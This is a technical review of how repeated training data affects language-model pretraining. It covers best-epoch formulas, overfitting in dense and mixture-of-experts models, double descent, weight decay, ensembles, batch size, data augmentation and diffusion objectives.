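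### Tokens and repetition

Most language models learn to predict each token from the tokens before it, and their loss is the cross-entropy averaged over tokens. A loss of 3.43 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 31 equally likely tokens. No model can reach a loss of zero on new text, because most sentences could continue in several ways.

The number of unique tokens is the length of the corpus, and the total token count includes every pass over it. The repetition rate is the total divided by the number of unique tokens, so a model that processes 1.6 billion tokens from a 200-million-token corpus has a repetition rate of 8. If training repeats the whole corpus, the repetition rate equals the number of epochs.

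Researchers have studied repetition in two ways. Some keep the corpus fixed and train for more epochs, which shows when another pass stops helping. Others keep the total number of training tokens fixed and repeat a smaller corpus more times, which shows how much worse repeated text is than fresh text. The two designs lead to different conclusions about how much repetition is too much, because a model can do worse than one trained on fresh text and still benefit from another epoch.

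### When validation loss turns up

For models that see each token once, a common rule is to use about 20 tokens per parameter. In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues studied what happens when text runs short, and found that up to about four epochs of repeated text were nearly as good as fresh text. They described the declining value of repetition with a formula, which Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, restate as

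$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-r/R^{*}}\right)$$

where $U$ is the number of unique tokens, $r$ the number of passes after the first, and $R^{*}$ a fitted constant. The model then learns as much as it would from $D'$ fresh tokens. However large $r$ gets, $D'$ never falls, so according to this formula extra epochs can be useless but never harmful. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, point out that the 2023 study left out most of the overfitted runs when it fitted the formula.

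In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 150 million parameters on 75 million tokens for 100 epochs. Validation loss reached its lowest value, 4.015, at epoch 16. It then rose for the remaining 84 epochs and ended well above its level after one epoch.

Other models reach their best epoch earlier or later. The table adds results from Kim and colleagues and from Min's *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026). Both studies tuned weight decay, the learning rate and the number of epochs for each model.

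| Experiment | Parameters | Unique tokens | Tokens per parameter | Best epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 150 million | 75 million | 0.5 | 16 |
| Kim and colleagues | 300 million | 200 million | 0.7 | 16 |
| Kim and colleagues | 1.4 billion | 200 million | 0.14 | 8 |
| Min, batches of 64 | 153 million | 1 billion | 6.5 | 112 |
| Min, batches of 64 | 474 million | 1 billion | 2.1 | 32 |
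| Min, batches of 64 | 1.5 billion | 1 billion | 0.7 | 20 |

The three experiments with 0.5 to 0.7 tokens per parameter have best epochs between 16 and 20, although their corpora differ in size by a factor of 13. In *Dual-Objective Language Models*, Samuel and Charpentier (2025) got a result close to Min's for a similar model. Their 470-million-parameter models began to overfit at about 32 passes over a billion tokens, but did not overfit with 16 passes over two billion tokens.

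Larger models therefore overfit after fewer epochs, and more text delays it. Min fitted a formula to nine combinations of model size and corpus size, all trained with an improved recipe:

$$E = 37.6\; N^{-0.70}\; U^{0.51}$$

where $E$ is the epoch at which the loss comes within 0.001 of its minimum, $N$ is the number of parameters in billions and $U$ the number of unique tokens in billions. Doubling the model cuts the best number of epochs by 38%, and doubling the corpus raises it by 43%. If both double, it falls by 12%.

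Ni and colleagues found a similar pattern for diffusion language models. Training hides a random share of the tokens, and the model predicts them from all the others instead of reading from left to right. The best epoch for these models scales as $U^{0.39}/N^{0.55}$.

Min's formula overestimates the best epoch for the smaller corpora in the table. It gives about 38 epochs for both Chen's model and Kim's 300-million-parameter model, but each experiment found 16. This is partly because the recipe delays overfitting, and may also be because neither corpus is within the range Min measured (333 million to 3 billion tokens). Someone with a small corpus could treat the formula as an upper limit and watch the validation loss. The exact epoch often matters little because, according to Min, the loss curves are very flat near their minimum.

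### Performance on tasks declines later

A model's validation loss can rise without the model getting worse at answering questions. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* tracked an ordinary next-token model with a billion parameters through 64 epochs on 1.5 billion tokens, and measured how improbable the right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions were under the model. Both became more improbable once the model started to overfit, which raised the loss. But the wrong answers became improbable faster, so the gap between right and wrong kept widening.

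This is the language-model version of the overconfidence seen in image classifiers, whose loss could also rise while their accuracy held or improved.

The protection is limited, since the larger models did worse on both the tasks and the loss when the same researchers trained next-token models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on a billion tokens for 96 epochs. Kim and colleagues found that, across separately trained models, lower validation loss was associated with fewer errors on three standard question sets. Min found that the batch size with the lowest loss also tended to give the best task results, though the task results were noisier. Validation loss therefore seems to be a good guide for choosing between training recipes, but using it to decide when to end a run seems likely to stop training too early.

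### Repetition when the total stays fixed

*Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared dense models with mixture-of-experts models, holding the total number of training tokens fixed at 20 per active parameter and raising the repetition rate from 1 to 1,024. In a mixture-of-experts model, part of each layer consists of many parallel blocks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The model has far more parameters than it uses for any one token, so it can be larger without needing more computation.

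Mixture-of-experts models had a lower loss on fresh text than dense models with the same number of active parameters. Dense models could be trained on the same text about 8 times with little damage, and mixture-of-experts models about 4 times. The dense models were better from 32 repetitions on. The table shows the average loss over five runs of two models, each with 80 million active parameters. The mixture-of-experts model has 244 million parameters in total and uses 4 of its 64 experts per token.

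| Model | Repetition rate | Training loss | Loss on new web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1 | 4.57 | 4.86 |
| Dense | 32 | 4.27 | 5.27 |
| Mixture of experts | 1 | 4.26 | 4.53 |
| Mixture of experts | 32 | 3.17 | 6.04 |

The damage from repetition increases with the total number of parameters, including those a given token does not use. A dense model with 194 million parameters responded to repetition about as strongly as mixture-of-experts models with 158 million and 244 million parameters in total, although each of the latter had only 80 million active parameters. Adding experts or making them larger increased the damage, even though the computation per token stayed the same.

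The pattern was nearly the same for web pages, program code, scientific papers and encyclopedia articles. It also didn't change when Jha and colleagues quadrupled the total training tokens, which quadrupled the unique tokens at each repetition rate. This is hard to reconcile with Min's finding that more text delays overfitting. But under Min's formula, four times as much text would change the best epoch by only a factor of two, which is a single step on the grid of repetition rates that Jha and colleagues used, so the disagreement may be smaller than it looks.

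They also examined why extra experts make repetition worse. The router's choices settle early. A tenth of the way through training, 60% of tokens went to the same main expert as 200 steps earlier, and by the end more than 95% did. Each expert was therefore trained repeatedly on the same small share of the corpus. When the researchers switched off one expert at a time, the loss rose more in models trained on repeated text, which means that the experts had become more specialised. Dropout reduced both the specialisation and the overfitting but left the router's choices as fixed as before, so the harm seems to come more from what the experts learn than from how the router assigns tokens.

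Mixture-of-experts models outperformed dense ones even beyond 64 repetitions when trained with strong dropout or random masking of whole expert outputs. Strong dropout hurt performance at low repetition rates, and no method matched training on fresh text.

When models trained on repeated scientific papers mixed with fresh web text, the loss on scientific papers rose less if they were a small part of the mix. Web text did not have this effect for repeated program code, perhaps because code has less in common with web text than scientific papers do.

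### Loss falls again at extreme repetition

As Jha and colleagues raised the repetition rate further, validation loss peaked and then fell, which they call double descent. The total number of tokens is fixed, so each doubling of the repetition rate halves the corpus. For the dense 80-million-parameter model, the corpus shrinks from 1.6 billion tokens at a rate of 1 to about 3 million at a rate of 512, where the training loss is below 0.01. The name fits because, at some rate in between, the corpus is just small enough for the model to memorise.

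The error of the linear model with 200 parameters also peaked and then fell only partway back as its training set shrank from 400 examples to 100. Likewise, a tiny corpus is still not a good training set, even though performance recovers at extreme repetition.

The timing fits this explanation. A larger model should be able to memorise a larger corpus, and the dense model with 200 million parameters reached a training loss below 0.01 at a rate of only 160, with 25 million unique tokens. The two most extreme settings fit less well, because validation loss levelled off and may have risen again at rates of about 33,000 and one million. The corpus had about 50,000 tokens at the first of these rates and fewer than 2,000 at the second, which is less than a single training sequence.

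A similar peak appears when only a small part of the training text repeats. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026), 90% of the training tokens are fresh and the other 10% come from a pool of documents that the model sees many times. The researchers kept the 10% fixed and varied the size of the pool. Loss was highest at intermediate repeat counts, typically about 3% above that of a model trained without repetition. Loss falls slowly as computation increases, so a small rise in loss is equivalent to a large cut in computation. At the worst setting, a model with 344 million parameters did only as well as a model trained on fresh text with 67% of the computation.

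The worst setting depended on the size of the model. The smallest model, with 34 million parameters, did worst with about 1,400 repeats of 50,000 tokens, while the 344-million-parameter model did worst with 155 repeats of 4.5 million tokens.

They explain the peak with a linear regression in which the model has only some of the inputs that determine the target. The missing inputs act like noise, which partly averages out across different examples. Copies of one example have the same noise, so repeating an example gives its noise more weight without averaging it out.

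Suppose the model has 100 inputs, 9,000 fresh examples and another 1,000 rows for repeated ones. From their formula, the excess error as a share of the noise variance is roughly:

| How the 1,000 rows are filled | Excess error |
|---|---|
| 1,000 different examples | 1.0% |
| 10 examples, 100 copies each | 3.7% |
| 1 example, 1,000 copies | 1.9% |

A single example repeated a thousand times makes the model fit that example's noise almost exactly, but this affects only one of the 100 directions in which the weights can move. Ten examples repeated a hundred times each are enough to shift the weights along ten directions. With a thousand different examples, no single one has much influence. The damage is greatest when there are enough repeated examples to affect many directions and enough copies of each to matter.

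### Weight decay and model size

Kim and colleagues asked how good a model trained on a fixed corpus can get with unlimited computation. They used 200 million tokens of web text. With the usual weight decay of 0.1 and the learning rate and number of epochs tuned for each size, a model with 1.4 billion parameters had a higher loss than one with 600 million. Increasing the size tenfold reduced the loss by less than 0.1.

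They then tuned weight decay as well, changing one setting at a time, up or down, until no single change improved the model. The last two columns of the table are calculated. AdamW, the optimiser they used, shrinks every weight at each step by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay. The loss comes from a curve they fitted to their results.

| Parameters | Learning rate | Epochs | Weight decay | Shrinkage per step | Loss from the fitted curve |
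|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.003 | 16 | 0.8 | 0.24% | 3.78 |
| 300 million | 0.003 | 16 | 1.6 | 0.48% | 3.60 |
| 600 million | 0.001 | 8 | 3.2 | 0.32% | 3.51 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.001 | 8 | 3.2 | 0.32% | 3.47 |

With these settings the loss fell steadily with size, and the curve is

$$\text{loss} = \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}} + 3.43$$

with $N$ in billions of parameters. This is what the theory of optimal ridge regression predicts, and Kim and colleagues cite that theory. Larger models needed a higher weight decay setting, but they also needed a lower learning rate, so the actual shrinkage per step did not rise steadily with size. At a learning rate of 0.001, the usual weight decay of 0.1 shrinks the weights by only 0.01% per step.

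The constant 3.43 is the estimated loss of an infinitely large model. It comes from fitting a curve with three adjustable numbers to only four model sizes, though it changed by at most 0.02 between three repetitions of the experiment. Most of the benefit of increasing model size comes at smaller sizes, and according to the curve, the 1.4-billion-parameter model is within 0.04 of the limit. This model did as well as the best untuned models would have done with 2.09 times as much text.

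### Averaging several models

A single large model was not the best use of the computation. Kim and colleagues trained several models that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the data, and averaged their logits. For probabilities, this amounts to multiplying the models' predictions for each token, taking the $K$-th root and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. The loss of the combined prediction on a token $y$ is then

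$$-\ln p(y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} -\ln p_i(y) \;+\; \ln Z, \qquad Z = \sum_{k}\prod_{i=1}^{K} p_i(k)^{1/K}$$

$Z$ is at most 1, so the combined loss is never higher than the average loss of the members, and it is lower whenever their predictions differ. Suppose two models choose between two words, and one gives the right word a probability of 0.9 while the other gives it 0.1. Their losses are 0.105 and 2.303, which average 1.204. The combined probability is 0.5, with a loss of 0.693. This relation between the combined and average losses is the cross-entropy counterpart of the identity that explains why TabM's overfitted members predict well together.

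Kim and colleagues estimated a limit of 3.34 for an ensemble of infinitely many 300-million-parameter members. An ensemble of three was better than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. Retuning the members for use in an ensemble lowered the limit to 3.27. The best members trained for longer and with less weight decay than the best single model, so each one was more overfitted. When the size of the members also grows without limit, the estimate is 3.17, but this is much less certain because it relies on one extrapolation on top of another. The best ensemble they trained, of five 1.4-billion-parameter models, did as well as the untuned recipe would have with 3.75 times as much text.

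Running an ensemble takes a lot of computation because every member has to process every token. To avoid this, Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight models generate new text, then trained one new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of the real and generated text. The ensemble had a loss of 3.32 and the new model 3.36, while the best model of that size trained only on the real text had a loss of 3.57. Even text generated by a single 300-million-parameter model helped a new model of the same size, which reached a loss of about 3.43.

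These results only partly apply to a model that is already trained. Kim and colleagues continued training Llama 3.2, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Average accuracy on three sets of maths problems was 30.6% with the standard settings, 34.5% with smaller batches, and 35.8% with both smaller batches and repeated epochs. An ensemble of eight models reached 40.6%, compared with 39.2% for a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens. More weight decay did not help here.

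### Batch size and the order of the text

Min studied a setting that Kim and colleagues had chosen in advance. A batch is the set of sequences the model processes before each update, and language models of this size usually train with batches of 512 or more. Min trained models on a billion tokens with different batch sizes and tuned the learning rate, weight decay and number of epochs for each size.

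| Parameters | Lowest loss, batches of 512 | Lowest loss, batches of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 153 million | 3.416 | 3.332 |
| 474 million | 3.136 | 3.093 |
| 1.5 billion | 3.124 | 2.977 |

Batches of 64 were close to the best for all three models, while larger and smaller batches did worse. Tuning the batch size also moved the best epoch later, from 8 to 20 for the largest model and from 40 to 112 for the smallest. With batches of 512, the 1.5-billion-parameter model eventually had a lower training loss but a higher validation loss than with batches of 64, so the large batches led to more overfitting. Min attributes the difference to the noise in small-batch gradients, which acts as a mild regulariser. With batches of 16, the extra steps made the model fit its training text more closely without improving it on new text.

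Weight decay mattered less once the batch size was right. With batches of 64, the value that was best after one epoch (0.3) was still the best at the end of training. Tuning weight decay was important with batches of 512 or with less text per parameter.

Min then changed how the text is presented in each epoch. One version repeats the same sequences in the same order, as Kim and colleagues did. Another shuffles the sequences. A third, called repacking, shuffles the documents and cuts them into new sequences each epoch. The table gives the lowest loss of the 1.5-billion-parameter model. In the last row, the model also uses one set of weights for both reading and predicting tokens, and weight decay applies to those weights too.

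| Presentation of the text | Batches of 64 | Batches of 512 |
|---|---|---|
| Same sequences, same order | 3.011 | 3.205 |
| Shuffled sequences | 2.977 | 3.124 |
| Repacked documents | 2.971 | 3.064 |
| Repacked, with shared and decayed token weights | 2.946 | 3.030 |

The gain from repacking was ten times as large with large batches as with small ones, probably because small batches already provide some of the same regularisation. With all the changes applied, the largest model's best epoch moved to 32 and the smallest model's to 240.

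Kim and colleagues' 1.4-billion-parameter model needed a weight decay of 3.2, while Min's 1.5-billion-parameter model needed 0.3 at the same learning rate, which shrank its weights about a tenth as much per step. Differences between the experiments could explain this gap. Kim's model had 200 million tokens and Min's had a billion, and Min found that weight decay matters more when text is scarcer. Kim's models also saw the same sequences in the same order every time, which Min found to cause more overfitting. Kim and colleagues also chose their batch size from single-pass training, where overfitting to repeated text can't occur. Nobody has repeated Kim's experiment at 200 million tokens with Min's recipe, so it is unknown how much weight decay would be needed in that case.

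The same calculation explains another apparent conflict. Jha and colleagues tried weight decays from 0.05 to 0.4 and saw no measurable effect. But their learning rate was 0.0004, so even their highest setting shrank the weights by only 0.016% per step, 15 to 30 times less than Kim's tuned settings. Their result shows that small changes to the usual weight decay do little, but they did not test decay as strong as Kim's. They also cite a 2026 study by Justin Lovelace and colleagues in which a tenfold increase in weight decay cut a fitted measure of overfitting by about 70% at high repetition rates but made single-pass training worse.

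### Changing the text between passes

Repacking changes where sequences begin and end, but not the words. Data augmentation alters the examples themselves, so the model rarely trains on the same prediction problem twice. Chen and colleagues tested several kinds of augmentation on their model with 150 million parameters, and measured validation loss with all of them turned off.

| Change to the training text | Lowest loss | Epoch |
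|---|---|---|
| None | 4.015 | 16 |
| Replace 15% of input tokens with random ones | 3.841 | 28 |
| Hide 15% of input tokens | 3.910 | 28 |
| Reverse half of the sequences | 3.910 | 32 |
| Move the middle of a passage to its end, for half of the sequences | 3.947 | 16 |
| Predict a token up to 5 places ahead, usually the next one | 3.870 | 60 |
| Predict a token up to 5 places ahead, all distances equally often | 4.016 | 32 |

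The best combination of changes replaced a small share of tokens with random ones, reversed sequences and trained the model to predict further ahead, reaching a loss of 3.805. Replacing tokens with random ones worked better than hiding them, perhaps because the model has to detect the wrong tokens from context. Changes that took the task too far from ordinary next-token prediction helped little. When the middle of passages was moved to the end, the loss reached its minimum as early as it did without any change, then rose steeply.

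Chen and colleagues used augmentation with a weight decay of only 0.033, a third of the usual value, and a learning rate of 0.0006, so the weights hardly shrank. Some of the gain from augmentation may therefore disappear in a model that is already well regularised, just as repacking helped Min's models less when the batches were small.

Training a diffusion language model augments the data, because it hides a different random selection of tokens every time. A sequence of $L$ tokens has $2^L$ possible selections, whereas a next-token model is always trained on the same $L$ beginnings of the sequence. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* reports a billion-parameter diffusion model that was still improving after 480 epochs on a billion tokens. It scored 56% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a passage, compared with 41% for the next-token model and 25%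 for guessing. Hiding 10% of the input tokens or using dropout improved the next-token model, but neither closed the gap. Diffusion models do eventually overfit, and they need over 100 times as much computation as next-token models to reach their best results.

Samuel and Charpentier combined next-token and diffusion training in one model. They trained 50 models on 32 billion tokens in total, with repetition rates up to 128, and varied how much weight each objective got. In their 128-repetition example, the pure next-token model learned quickly and then got much worse, while the pure diffusion model learned slowly without overfitting. The combined model learned quickly and didn't overfit. At 16 repetitions or fewer, adding a little diffusion training made almost no difference to next-token performance. The combined model works as an ordinary next-token model after training, so using it takes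 no extra computation.

### Do wider networks overfit later?

Wider language models overfit earlier on a fixed corpus, the opposite of what Montanari and Urbani's theory predicts for two-layer networks. Min's models with 474 million and 1.5 billion parameters both have 16 layers, but the larger one is twice as wide. With the improved recipe, the best epoch was 80 for the narrower model and 32 for the wider one.

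The theory covers a different case, in which the dataset grows in proportion to the network, and it measures time in gradient steps multiplied by the learning rate. As a rough comparison, Min's formulas imply that doubling both the parameters and the text lowers the best number of epochs by 12%. Each epoch then covers twice as much text, and Min's separate formula for the best batch size gives batches only 17% larger, so the best stopping point comes after about 50% more steps. The theory predicts that the time at which overfitting starts doubles, so the two results agree in direction and are at least similar in size.

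This is weak support for the theory, which describes full-batch gradient descent on random inputs with no weight decay, whereas Min's models use AdamW, small batches and real text. The point of lowest loss is also only a proxy for the start of overfitting. More importantly, the theory's testable prediction is about the ratio between overfitting time and feature-learning time, and none of these experiments measured when the models learned their features. Still, it is fairly clear that a larger model needs fewer epochs on a fixed corpus.

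### Does early stopping help only near the interpolation threshold?

Nakkiran and colleagues suggested in 2019 that early stopping helps only networks that can just about fit their training data. In the language-model experiments, it helped a wider range of networks. Min's models with 6.5 and 0.7 tokens per parameter, trained on a billion tokens, each had a best epoch after which training no longer helped. In Kim's experiments, a model with 0.14 tokens per parameter did best after only 8 epochs. Models much too small to fit their training data do seem not to need early stopping, or at least to need it much later. Min's smallest model, trained on 3 billion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter, was still improving after 640 epochs, when the run ended for lack of computation.

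Nakkiran and colleagues mostly counted wrong answers by image classifiers, while the language-model studies measure cross-entropy, which also penalises overconfidence. Counting wrong answers would make early stopping look less necessary for language models too, because their performance on multiple-choice tasks gets worse later than their loss does.

In the image experiments, a peak over training time appeared only when some labels were wrong. Text contains something like label noise throughout, because the next word is partly unpredictable even for a perfect model. Kim and colleagues extrapolated their results to unlimited text and still got a loss of about 1.9. A model that memorises a corpus has to memorise everything unpredictable in it, and it can start with the easiest passages long before it could fit the whole corpus.

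Training length also differs. Nakkiran and colleagues trained their image classifiers for up to 4,000 epochs, and some recovered after getting worse. Chen and colleagues stopped after 100 epochs, while the loss was still rising. In some of Jha and colleagues' runs with very high repetition rates, validation loss peaked and then fell, so a language model can recover if training continues long enough. In these studies, continuing past the rise never produced a better model than stopping at the first minimum.
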